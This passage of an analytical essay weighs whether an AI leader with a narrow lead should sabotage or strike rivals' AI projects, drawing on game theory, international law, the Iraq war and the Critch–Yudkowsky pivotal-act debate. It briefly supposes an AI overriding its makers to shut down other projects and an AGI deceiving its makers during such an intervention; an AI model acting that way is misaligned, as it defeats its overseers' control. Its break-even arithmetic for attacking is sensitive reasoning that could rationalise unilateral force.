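The headlines varied in accuracy. TechRadar's began "Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI", as though Stokes had recommended the option he ranked as the most dangerous. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) was more accurate, since Stokes did want the government to consider strikes. His defenders can fairly say that a state should think about a decision before it has to make one, but an agency that has spent a year choosing targets will also have a plan ready when a nervous president asks for one.

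Stokes's own doubts about how readily AGI would turn into power also weaken the case for an attack. If those doubts are justified, a government that started a war to keep China from getting AGI might be fighting to prevent something that would have changed little.

Chinese commentators noticed the idea at once. On 4 September the news site Guancha ran a headline calling it "extremely reckless" and accused its author of pushing technological competition towards a hot war. The phrase probably came from William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who had said that striking Chinese data centres because of how they might be used in future "would be the height of recklessness".

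The Global Times, a nationalist newspaper owned by the Communist Party, went further in a commentary that called talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It stressed CNAS's closeness to the government, noting that Kurt Campbell, a co-founder, had later been the White House's Indo-Pacific coordinator. It also quoted Stokes as saying that the task was to "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and took this as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy all along. Stokes's full sentence described how officials had once learned about nuclear weapons.

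A newspaper commentary isn't a government's position, and the Global Times is often harsher than Chinese diplomats. But the episode shows how easily the two sides could misread each other. Within about a week, and with no military movement, an American headline presented a recommendation to hold an exercise as an instruction to bomb, and a Chinese newspaper treated the recommendation as a sign of official intentions. An actual attack would be even harder to explain, even if the leader intended it as a limited measure against one dangerous laboratory.

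TechRadar asked Stokes's readers whether China would be justified in bombing American data centres because the United States might misuse AGI, if the United States may bomb Chinese ones for the same reason.

### Data centres in the Gulf war

In March 2026, Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. TechRadar reports that the strikes knocked out some American military computing, and takes this as evidence that attacks on AI systems can be fairly effective.

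Analysts cited by The Washington Times (2026) said that the United States and Iran had each attacked data centres in the Middle East. According to the newspaper's sources, one of these centres processed the bank transactions through which Iran's Revolutionary Guards were mostly paid. The Guards reportedly threatened to hit the Stargate AI data centre in the Emirates if American forces bombed Iran's electricity grid.

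Iran could not bomb the American power grid, so it made that threat against a different kind of target, one that was valuable, within reach and in a third country. A rival that lost its AI laboratories might likewise choose a target that had nothing to do with AI. Protecting the leader's own laboratories would then not make the leader, or the countries that host its data centres, any safer.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that this sort of exposure is making decisions about where to build the most advanced AI infrastructure strategic, and that governments should ask which assets and kinds of work can safely be in which countries. Whether a leader with a small lead could survive a rival's response would therefore depend partly on where it had chosen to build years earlier.

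The Gulf strikes are limited evidence of how rivals would respond to an attack on their AI projects. Iran and the United States were already at war, so the strikes don't show whether an attack on a data centre would start one. Nor were they meant to stop anyone from developing a model. Interrupting a bank's payments or a military service can be useful to an attacker even if engineers restore it within days, whereas a developer that loses a data centre can often continue its work elsewhere. And Iran has no known nuclear weapon, so American planners did not have to fear nuclear retaliation of the kind China could carry out.

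They do refute the comfortable assumption that governments would leave commercial data centres alone because civilians depend on them.

### The race as a game

Nobody has observed an attack of this kind between AI powers, so analysts have used game theory and exercises with human players. For example, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses the idea of an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice.

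People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each of two players can hold back or race, and each does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. If this description is right, promises to hold back are useless unless somebody enforces them.

Katzke and Futerman think it is the wrong description. In what they call a trust dilemma, each state would rather hold back if it expects the other to hold back, and would rather race if it expects the other to race. The game then has two equilibria, one with restraint on both sides and one with a race. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 each if both states hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table has to be read with the second player's payoff first, or it doesn't match their text.)

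Let *q* be the chance, in a state's view, that the other side will hold back. Restraint is then worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. On these figures, a state would have to be very suspicious of the other side to race. But Katzke and Futerman also say that their analysis holds if states prefer mutual restraint only mildly, and the trust a state needs depends heavily on how strong that preference is. The next table varies the value of mutual restraint and keeps the other payoffs fixed.

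| Value of mutual restraint | A state should hold back only if the chance that its rival will is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 11% |
| 5 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 2.2 | 83% |
| 1.5 | no chance is high enough |

In the last row, the trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma. As Katzke and Futerman claim, a mild preference for restraint keeps mutual restraint an equilibrium. But states will reach it only if they are almost sure of each other's restraint, and an attack could destroy that confidence at once.

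Their other example shows why a worried state might race anyway. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it considers these outcomes equally bad, it will build. But the 20% is an estimate of China's behaviour, and if an agreement with inspections brought it below 10%, the United States would do better to hold back.

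Neither player in the game can attack or sabotage the other, and neither is ahead. The game can show that racing isn't inevitable, but not what a leader gains or loses by attacking.

### A lead, enmity and cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a model that does include a lead. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has an ability level and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, its level of precaution, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a competitor wins safely, where *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds losing.

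Suppose two teams know each other's ability, and the leader is ahead in ability by *L* and takes precautions *s*. The follower can overtake it by cutting its own precautions to just below *s* − *L*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *L*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore prefers to overtake when *s* is greater than *L*/*e*. A leader that wants to stay in front can take precautions of at most *L*/*e*, so a narrower lead allows fewer precautions.

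If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's precautions can be at most 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Doubling the lead would reduce that chance to 20%. So in the model, even a leader without ambition has a motive to lengthen a narrow lead, since a longer one would let it be more careful.

Armstrong and his co-authors didn't model attacks, but their result suggests what an attack might do. Suppose an attack lengthens the lead by half, from 0.2 to 0.3, but makes the two sides complete enemies, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1. The leader can then take precautions of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%. An attack makes the race safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. If enmity is already at its maximum, an attack can only make the race safer, at least in this model, where the follower can't strike back.

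MAIM needs states to see their rivals' progress clearly. But in a model of an AI race, Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows the race is close has a reason to cut corners. Better intelligence might therefore make a threat of sabotage more reliable but also make developers more reckless. This result deserves little weight, since real precautions don't vary along a single scale and developers may care about safety for other reasons.

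### What players do

People in exercises can do things that a modeller didn't think of. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising held over four years. In the game, teams play governments and leading AI companies. Over several rounds, they decide what to research and how to deal with one another, and facilitators work out the consequences.

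In a simulation game, races tended to be destabilising, and cybersecurity mattered a great deal. Players often made international agreements, though these didn't always hold. Katzke and Futerman cite the game because its runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that a lagging state will probably feel justified in attacking if no treaty guarantees its independence once a rival deploys radically transformative AI.

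These exercises give some support to the forecast that rivals would use force, even though the states in them merely expected to lose. A state that had already been attacked would presumably feel more justified. But the evidence is weak. It consists of patterns that facilitators noticed, with no comparison group, and the same facilitators decided whether an attack succeeded. The players knew the exercise was about the dangers of an AI race and may have wanted something dramatic to happen. They also faced none of the destruction that a real war could cause.

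The bias could run the other way on one point, because players in a game can usually see that their opponents are in the same room and have the same briefing. This makes some misunderstandings less likely in a game than between Washington and Beijing.

None of these models or exercises includes a state that could survive its rival's success. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes its strategy's name from nuclear planning, where riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond. A rival confident that it could survive a period of inferiority would put *x* much lower and have less reason to respond in haste, but it would find that confidence hard to keep once the leader had attacked it.

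## What would the act do to trust and legitimacy?

Unlike a leader with a decisive advantage, one that is four months ahead still needs other people's trust, because it buys chips from other companies, recruits from its competitors and works under a government that can close it down. Andrew Critch argued in a 2022 criticism of pivotal acts that merely intending to carry one out would damage such relationships, perhaps years before the leader had the means to attack.

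### What the intention does

Critch imagines an organisation that plans to build AGI and then use it to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counts as force anything that violates private property or the norms of public communication, or threatens to. The plan might therefore involve hacking, tiny robots that wreck hardware, or a flood of machine-written publicity against competitors, and physically hurt nobody. He expects four kinds of harm:

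1. The staff come to see neighbouring organisations as adversaries, and those organisations stop cooperating with them.
2. As the team grows, its members no longer all know one another. A recruit who doubts the plan looks like a possible defector, and suspicion spreads.
3. If the team gets a powerful system, it feels pressure to use it before competitors can shut the team down or protect themselves.
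4. People leave and talk. Rival developers learn that the organisation is prepared to break into their property, and they take more risks to get AGI first.

These are predictions, and Critch names no organisation that has gone through all this.

The fourth has the best support. Emails disclosed in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show that in May 2015 Sam Altman suggested to Musk that, if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They founded OpenAI that December. In 2017 two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, told Musk that they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under the head of Google's DeepMind, but that they also didn't want a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator. Fear of what a rival might do with AGI therefore helped create a new competitor and later divided its founders.

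But DeepMind had announced no plan to attack anyone. The OpenAI emails show that fear makes people race, but not how much more they would race if they knew of such a plan. One of Critch's readers objected that it would add little because developers already have so many reasons to race. The emails fit that objection as well as they fit Critch's argument.

A plan for preemptive action might well leak. If fifty employees know of it and each has a 2% chance of disclosing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%.

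There is less evidence for the first three harms. The angry Chinese newspaper column about CNAS's proposed exercise suggests that outsiders can take offence when preemptive action is merely contemplated, but it doesn't show that a partner was lost. The experience of armed forces counts against the idea that contemplating an attack creates suspicion and rashness inside the team. Orvil Anderson taught American officers the advantages of an atomic attack for about three years, and the air force neither fell apart nor attacked. But its officers worked under a president who made the decision. A company with a secret plan has no such outside authority, so its staff would have to trust one another's judgement about when to strike.

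Critch argues in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that a chief executive who hires people willing to violate other companies' property has to wonder whether they will copy his own company's AI onto a thumb drive and use it against him, for what they see as the greater good. This is also conjecture, but the difficulty is real, because the company would be choosing staff for their readiness to break rules while relying on them to keep its most valuable secret.

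Renouncing the plan might not fully reassure rivals either. Another reader pointed out that an AI strongly disposed to prevent disasters might shut down dangerous projects whatever its makers intended. A competitor would have to allow for that possibility even if it believed everything the leader said.

### Who should be able to shut down dangerous AI

Critch thinks humanity should develop the ability to destroy AI hardware in emergencies, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building AGI unsafely. His example is a set of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, which would disable electronics with less incidental damage than bombing. But he opposes AI developers planning to build and use such devices themselves.

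His first reason is that an AGI that planned or carried out the intervention might be deceiving its makers, so the attack would combine the dangers of using an untested system and invading other people's property. His second is that a developer is a competitor in the race, so others will read its plan as a bid to win. A fire brigade may break down doors in an emergency, but people would feel differently about a shopkeeper who trained his staff to break into the shop across the street, even if he sincerely worried about fires.

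Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the public version was obviously impossible in real life. He said it should be vastly easier to get governments to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and he challenged Critch to do that. He also denied that sharing the work among many institutions made it less frightening, because someone would still have to monitor every computer in the world and decide what to do to countries that refused. He asked who would control the weapons. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how alarming any such plan is.

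Yudkowsky is right that vague proposals sound gentler than they are. A network of pulse devices controlled by the US government would frighten the Chinese government about as much as one owned by an American company. Critch's distinction therefore helps only if the people who hold the emergency powers answer to someone other than the leader.

*Article XII*, part of a draft treaty against artificial superintelligence published in 2025, would let member states sabotage AI projects, seize chips or destroy hardware if they had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would first have to try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. A state that acted would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop, and the treaty's executive council would review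 its actions. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

These rules address several of Critch's worries. Everyone would know in advance what provokes an attack, and the attacker could not use the attack to get ahead, because members would also be giving up superintelligence. A leader acting alone gives its rivals neither assurance. However, the draft would also permit attacks on states that never signed it, and those states would have as much reason to feel threatened as before.

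### Does the warning discourage clear thinking?

Critch wrote partly to discourage people from joking that an AI company should melt all the chip factories as soon as it had AGI. He had often heard people say this at effective altruism events and then explain that they hadn't meant it, but he had also met at least a dozen people who did mean it. He worried that outsiders who couldn't tell the two groups apart would be frightened.

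One critic thought that making the subject shameful would be more dangerous than the jokes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act. If researchers avoid the topic to protect their reputations, the people who face that decision will have to improvise, without years of public scrutiny to draw on. The critic also distinguished making an activity "safer" from making people safer overall. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, American regulators restricted testing to reduce the risk of harm from faulty tests, but the lack of tests did much more harm. A rule against pivotal acts might likewise prevent the harm that such acts cause while leaving people exposed to a greater harm.

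This is a good argument for studying the subject, but the 10% figure limits its force against stigma. If there is a 10% chance that an act is needed, stigma is still worth having unless the harm it does when an act is needed is more than nine times the good it does when one isn't. Another participant put the chance that a deliberately planned pivotal act is the solution at 2 to 5%, and thought the pressure on these forums was instead against gradual proposals, which people tended to dismiss as unworkable.

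An AI company that recruits people for an attack threatens its rivals, while a researcher who studies whether the attack would succeed threatens nobody and may well conclude that it would fail. Critch's warning is mainly about such companies, and his own essay discusses pivotal acts publicly. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when a developer's own safety team studies the question. Publishing the team's results would help, because rivals would have less reason to imagine something worse.

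### The law on striking first

Australian Institute of International Affairs' *America's Airstrikes on Iran* quotes Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids "the threat or use of force against the territorial integrity or political independence" of another state. Threatening to bomb a data centre in another state is therefore normally illegal, even if nobody carries out the threat. Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, by the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, lists the three exceptions: the other state's consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence under Article 51.

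Lawyers disagree about when a state may act in self-defence. On the strictest view, it may do so only once an armed attack has started. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, cited in Middle East Eye, says that some states accept self-defence against an imminent attack, while others, especially in the Global South, do not. The usual test for an imminent attack comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The test, as quoted in The Statesman, requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

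The American government has long favoured a looser idea of imminence, particularly for weapons of mass destruction. In *War against Iran*, Grunstein (2026) defends the American and Israeli attack of February 2026 on this basis. He argues that Iran had been waging war on the United States for decades and was about to get nuclear weapons, and that a state in a continuing conflict needn't show a new imminent threat each time it strikes.

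Few international lawyers would extend self-defence to a weapon that a rival may have in a few years. Chris Gevers, a law professor quoted in Mail & Guardian's *Khamenei killing puts limits of self-defence under UN Charter to the test* (2026), says that dangerous capabilities aren't enough to justify force, because each state could then decide for itself when the Charter applied. Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025) defends Israel's attack of June 2025 as an escalation of a war already under way, but accepts that force against a threat that isn't imminent is probably unlawful, and notes that the Security Council took this approach to the bombing of Osirak.

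An AI leader's case would be weaker than any of these. Corn and Jensen consider it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. If the leader mainly fears that its rival will cause an accident, it isn't responding to a planned attack. International law recognises a plea of necessity for states that face a grave and imminent peril, but most lawyers think it can't excuse aggression.

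*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains nearly the same clause as the draft treaty discussed above, and claims that Article 51 may already justify pre-emptive action because superintelligence threatens everyone so quickly. That is a proposal to change the law. Member states could perhaps consent in advance to attacks on their own territory, but a treaty can't remove the Charter's protection from states that refuse to join.

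Some sabotage may be legal. Corn and Jensen think that corrupting the data on which a rival trains its AI would probably fall short of a use of force. It could still be an illegal intervention if the saboteur meant to coerce the rival over matters that international law leaves to each state, but they believe a carefully designed operation might break no rule. They stress that they aren't recommending this. If they are right, a government has some legal room for mild sabotage but much less for destroying hardware, which a pivotal act would probably require. Many lawyers think even Stuxnet was a use of force, although no government has called it one.

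Governments that attack still claim to be acting legally. After their strikes of June 2025, Israel and the United States sent letters to the United Nations invoking anticipatory and collective self-defence. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) describes these letters and finds the claims unjustified. The letters nevertheless suggest that both governments thought openly admitting the strikes were preventive would harm them.

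### Why a company is in a worse position

Only states can invoke Article 51. In the United States, a company that deliberately damaged a competitor's computers would break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which also covers attempts and conspiracies. Employees who agreed on such an attack and began preparing it might therefore be guilty of a crime before they had damaged anything. Bills in Congress to let companies hack back at their attackers have failed, and a competitor that is merely building a dangerous product has done less than a hacker. The managers could plead that they broke the law to prevent a greater harm, but courts generally accept this only if the harm was imminent and the defendant had no legal alternative. A company with four months to spare could have gone to the government.

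An attack on a foreign project might also break an American law from 1794 that forbids launching a private military expedition against a country at peace with the United States. Nobody knows whether a court would apply it to an attack by software.

The attack would also make it easier for the government to take the company's systems. When Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute in 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president who tried to take over a law-abiding AI company might lose for the same reason. But the computer crime law lets courts order the forfeiture of equipment used in the offence, so the attack would give the government a legal ground it might otherwise lack.

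The law is a weaker obstacle if the government wants the attack to happen. Prosecutors can decline to bring a case, and a president can pardon federal crimes. The rival's government would then have good reason to treat the company's attack as an act of the state.

### What the Iraq war did to American standing

The invasion of Iraq in March 2003 is the best modern test of whether an attacker loses legitimacy by starting a preventive war. In his 2002 national security strategy, President George W. Bush had argued for acting against emerging threats even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. The formal legal case for the invasion rested mostly on earlier Security Council resolutions about Iraq, but the political case was that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons, was trying to get nuclear ones, and might use them or give them to terrorists.

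Allied support for the 2003 invasion of Iraq was much weaker than for the 1991 war, when the Security Council had authorised force to free Kuwait and other countries paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost. France, Germany and Russia opposed the invasion. The White House listed nearly fifty supporting countries, but only Britain, Australia and Poland sent ground troops to join the United States in the invasion. Turkey's parliament fell a few votes short of approving passage for about 62,000 American soldiers, so the United States had to give up its plan for a large northern front.

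The Pew Research Center asked people in several countries for their opinion of the United States both before and after the war began. The table shows the percentage with a favourable view.

| Country | Summer 2002 | March 2003, before the invasion | May 2003 | March 2004 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 75 | 48 | 70 | 58 | 53 | 69 |
| France | 62 | 31 | 42 | 37 | 42 | 75 |
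| Germany | 60 | 25 | 45 | 38 | 31 | 64 |
| Turkey | 30 | 12 | 15 | 30 | 12 | 14 |

In Britain, France and Germany, opinion fell most before the bombing began, and in Turkey the fall before the war was as large as any later one. This is the best available support for Critch's claim that harm begins with the intention, although this government announced its intention publicly and Critch was thinking of a company whose plan leaks. Opinion in Europe partly recovered in May, when the war seemed to have ended quickly, which suggests that many people judged the attack by its results as well as its legality.

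Then the Americans found no weapons. In 2004 the Iraq Survey Group, the team the United States had sent to look for them, reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear programme in 1991. Pew's survey that spring found that large majorities in France and Germany thought American and British leaders had lied about the weapons. The share of Americans who thought the war was the right decision fell from 72% in March 2003 to 38% in early 2008. The missing weapons can't explain all of this decline, because thousands of American soldiers and far more Iraqis died in the years after the invasion.

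The mistake also made later warnings harder to believe. In August 2013 the British government asked parliament to support military action after a chemical attack in Syria. The chemical weapons were real this time, but the prime minister, David Cameron, acknowledged that Iraq had poisoned public opinion, and he lost the vote by 285 to 272.

An AI leader could have even more trouble justifying a preventive attack afterwards than the United States had after invading Iraq. The Americans occupied Iraq and could search it for weapons, so they learned whether they had been right. A leader that destroyed a rival's data centre from a distance couldn't search it, and the dangerous system it feared would never have existed, so a successful attack would look much like an unnecessary one. The leader would therefore need to persuade independent people of the danger beforehand, which it couldn't do if it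 kept its plan secret.

### The American norm against preventive war

Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at the US Military Academy, argues in *Preventive War and American Democracy* (2007) that for several decades after 1945, American politicians and citizens believed that starting a war without an imminent threat was plain aggression. Truman, for example, called preventive war a weapon of dictators. Silverstone thinks this norm decisively restrained the US response to growing Soviet and Chinese power. By the 1990s it had faded. Bill Clinton's government considered attacking North Korea's nuclear facilities, and George W. Bush's invaded Iraq, with little sign of the old moral objection.

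It is hard to show that the norm restrained American officials, because the military case against attacking the Soviet Union was also strong. Iraq in 2003 was a much weaker target, which could explain the change even if the norm had not declined. In Silverstone's favor, officials raised the moral objection even in secret papers such as NSC 68, where they had no public to impress.

If he is right, a leader's rivals can't rely on American public opinion to protect them, since nearly three-quarters of Americans supported the Iraq war when it began. They would have to judge whether the United States would hold back by how much it would lose by attacking, and a narrow American lead would reassure them more than American traditions would.

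### When the costs fade or stay small

Much of the damage that the Iraq war did to American standing after 2003 didn't last. By 2009, opinion of the United States in France and Germany was more favourable than before the war. In Indonesia, favourable opinion fell from 61% to 15% but had risen to 63% by 2009. Turkish opinion did not recover. The main reason for the recovery elsewhere was probably the election of Barack Obama, who had opposed the war.

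Governments forgave the invasion of Iraq faster than their citizens did. In May 2003, two months after it began, the Security Council voted 14 to 0 to lift sanctions on Iraq and recognise the authority of the occupying powers, with France, Germany and Russia in favour. Bush, Tony Blair and Australia's John Howard all won their next elections. After Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, the United States joined in the Security Council's condemnation and held back some fighter aircraft for about two months. Ten years later Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, thanked the Israeli general who had commanded the raid for making the 1991 war easier.

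The reaction to the attack on Iran in February 2026 was mild from the start. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) finds a broad consensus among international lawyers that the attack was illegal. American officials gave several justifications within days, and the White House's report to Congress didn't mention an imminent attack. Canada and Australia nevertheless supported the operation within hours. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said "this is not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Belgium's foreign minister admitted the operation broke the rules but called it justified for global security. Spain was the first EU country to oppose it clearly, and China and Russia condemned it.

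AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* predicts that once security experts understand superintelligence, states will have little difficulty justifying sabotage of a rival that tries to build it alone. This is possible, but the same change in attitudes would also justify sabotaging the leader, which is usually the state closest to building it.

Iran also had unusually little sympathy abroad. Its government had killed thousands of protesters in January 2026, and many Western governments already considered it a danger to its neighbours. An AI company with customers in a hundred countries would get more sympathy if attacked, as would a government that had broken no agreement. The attacker in 2026 was a superpower that its allies depended on for protection, and a company that acted preemptively could offer them nothing comparable.

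General unpopularity may matter less to a leader than losing one partner it can't replace. Nearly all the most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, from factories that depend on Dutch machines. The United States could invade Iraq without Turkey's help by taking a longer route, but a developer with a four-month lead might lose it if either supplier refused to sell.

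## Could acting still be better than waiting?

An attack is a poor way to win a race if it will probably fail, provoke a nuclear power and cut the leader off from its suppliers. But someone who expects a careless rival's AI to kill everyone might still choose to attack, because they think waiting will probably end even worse.

### If the alternative is extinction

Yudkowsky argued in a June 2022 essay that about two years after the leading developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to do so, since chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better methods. He concluded that somebody would have to carry out a pivotal act before that happened. He wrote that he would accept an AI that could do this with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

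He doubted that anyone knew how to build even that AI. In a 2023 article for Time, he later called on governments to halt large training runs worldwide and to bomb data centres if necessary to enforce the halt, even at some risk of nuclear war. Such a halt would also bind the leader, so it is quite unlike an attack by a leader that means to keep building.

A narrow lead makes his argument more urgent but its conclusion harder to carry out. If the rivals are four months behind instead of two years, the leader has less time to find another solution and is less able to stop them.

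In the discussion of Critch's second essay, one participant suggested that people who think disaster is almost certain will favour a gamble, while people who are slightly more hopeful will not. Another replied that a pivotal act is less like a throw of the dice than like the one key that fits a particular lock. That seems a fair description for a leader with a decisive advantage, but a leader without one can't tell whether its act would work, so it would be gambling.

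John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in comments on Critch's first essay that an opponent of unilateral action had to show either that such action is so bad that people should accept a much higher risk of extinction to avoid it, or that aiming for it would not reduce that risk much more than aiming for joint action by governments. He believed that aiming to act alone raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even allowing for how others would react.

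Critch replied that Wentworth was judging the act without considering the intentions that lead up to it, and that nobody can build a project capable of such an act without first causing fear and panic in other laboratories. Wentworth agreed that this was a drawback but said Critch had only listed the problems of acting alone and had never compared them with the difficulty of getting every major government to cooperate.

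Wentworth is right that only a comparison can settle the matter, but his estimate is hard to believe for a leader with a small lead. "Multiple orders of magnitude" means a factor of at least 100, so if such a leader has a 10% chance of stopping its rivals for good, the chance of success through cooperation would have to be 0.1% or less. About a year later, Wentworth was somewhat less pessimistic. He wrote that he deserved to lose some credit for having doubted that demonstrations of AI would move governments, since the world had edged closer to stopping the work, though he still expected no ban.

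### Where the break-even point lies

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack by the leader has a 10% chance of permanently stopping every careless rival. If the leader waits, there is a 50% chance of a disaster that kills everyone. If it attacks and succeeds, the danger is over. If it attacks and fails, the chance of disaster rises to 52%, because the rivals are now angrier and in more of a hurry.

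The attack then leaves a 0.9 × 52% = 46.8% chance of disaster, compared with 50% from waiting, so the leader should attack even though the attack will fail nine times out of ten. But if failure raises the chance of disaster to 60%, attacking leaves a 54% chance and the leader should wait. Waiting becomes the better choice once failure raises the chance of disaster above 50%/0.9, or about 55.6%, which is 5.6 percentage points more than the risk from waiting.

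More generally, let *a* be the chance that the attack succeeds, *h* the chance of disaster if the leader waits, and *k* the amount that a failed attack adds to *h*. Attacking is better if (1 − *a*)(*h* + *k*) is less than *h*, that is, if *a* is greater than *k*/(*h* + *k*). The table gives this minimum chance of success.

| Chance of disaster if the leader waits | Failure adds 1 point | Failure adds 5 points | Failure adds 10 points |
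|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 33% | 50% |
| 30% | 3% | 14% | 25% |
| 60% | 2% | 8% | 14% |
| 90% | 1% | 5% | 10% |

People who agree about an attack's prospects can therefore still disagree about whether to make it. Somebody who puts the risk of waiting, *h*, at 90% would need only a one-in-ten chance of success even if a failed attack made disaster certain, because failure would add only ten points to the risk. Somebody who puts *h* at 10% would need even odds if failure added the same ten points, raising the risk to 20%. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate *h*, and the managers who would order the attack would also be choosing the estimate that justifies it.

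The example also overstates the benefit of attacking because it assumes that success removes all danger. The leader would still have a powerful AI, which might be unsafe. If success left a 20% chance of disaster, the attack in the first example would reduce the total risk from 50% to 48.8%, an improvement of 1.2 percentage points instead of 3.2.

The example also leaves out the deaths in a war that humanity survived. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would kill about an eighth of everyone now alive. If only people now alive count, a 10% chance of such a war is as bad as about 1.2 points of extinction risk, which would cancel the remaining benefit. Someone who cares a great deal about future generations will give the war less weight, because humanity could recover from it but not from extinction. That may be why Yudkowsky could accept such a large risk to a billion lives.

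The same calculation can include Critch's point about intentions. A company has to plan for years before it can attack, and it will probably never get the opportunity. Suppose it has a 5% chance of reaching the point where it could act, and that acting would then lower the risk by 3.2 points. At the outset, the plan is worth 5% of 3.2, or 0.16 points. If the plan leaks and frightens other developers into raising the overall risk by 0.2 points, it does more harm than good. If the attack instead had a 50% chance of success, the plan would be worth 1.2 points, and a leak would have to raise the risk by more than that to outweigh the benefit. The harm from intending to attack is therefore most likely to outweigh the benefit for a leader whose attack would probably fail.

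To avoid that problem, one of Critch's readers proposed that nobody should found a company to commit a pivotal act, but that well-meaning people who happen to be able to carry one out should do so. He thought this norm would not speed up the race, because people who want power will take it regardless. The norm might work for somebody with an overwhelming advantage. But rivals would know about it and have to take it into account, much as they would a plan. A team that hadn't prepared would also be especially likely to misjudge a close case.

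A leader that waits can still try to reduce the risk in other ways. In the first example, any other measure that lowered the risk from 50% to below 46.8% would be better than the attack.

### Showing the danger to outsiders

Critch expects companies to develop surprising and dangerous abilities before they reach AGI. A company could demonstrate these abilities to influential people who had not believed them possible, and those people could then help regulate AI. That could start a pivotal process. In Critch's example, some companies would design the electromagnetic pulse devices he wants for emergencies, and several countries would separately install them. He considers this safer than one laboratory doing everything, because the change would come piece by piece. He admits this would involve many coordination problems and does not claim that humanity will solve them.

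Wentworth objected that the world had still not banned gain-of-function research, despite having ideas for regulating it and frightening demonstrations of it. Like Yudkowsky, he considered that a much easier case than AI. People know what a plague looks like, whereas the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and nobody stands to make a fortune from gain-of-function research.

His comparison is a serious warning, though governments did more than he acknowledged. The United States stopped funding some of this research from 2014 to 2017, and President Trump ordered another pause in 2025. These were temporary measures by one country, well short of a worldwide ban. Similar measures for AI might slow a few American projects without slowing the foreign rival.

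Another reader thought lawmakers might respond more strongly to AI than to gain-of-function research, which endangers individual people much more than it endangers governments. A convincing demonstration that an AI could overthrow a government would threaten lawmakers themselves. But it would also advertise what AI can do, and one sceptic expected impressive AI to create far more pressure to build it than to restrain it.

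Events in 2026 gave Critch some support. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release to keep hackers from exploiting it. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the model drew attention to the threat AI poses to cybersecurity, and that in May the American and Chinese presidents agreed to begin talks on AI. Analysts had said beforehand that both presidents were worried about cybersecurity, but also about autonomous weapons and new biological weapons, so the model may have had little to do with the agreement.

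For a developer with a narrow lead, the main weakness of persuasion is that it takes time. One critic of Critch argued that safety-conscious developers will already be slower than careless ones, and that any unnecessary step could be fatal if it led them to cut corners or finish too late. A company with a four-month lead that spent three months convincing officials would have one month left. It might lose less of its lead if the officials then slowed its domestic competitors, but they could not order a foreign rival to wait.

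Someone else suggested a compromise in which the leader builds a safe AGI, tries to persuade governments to act, and attacks alone only if they refuse. He acknowledged that this could easily end with the leader attacking alone, because it would have to decide how long to keep trying to persuade them. The smaller its lead, the sooner it would stop trying.

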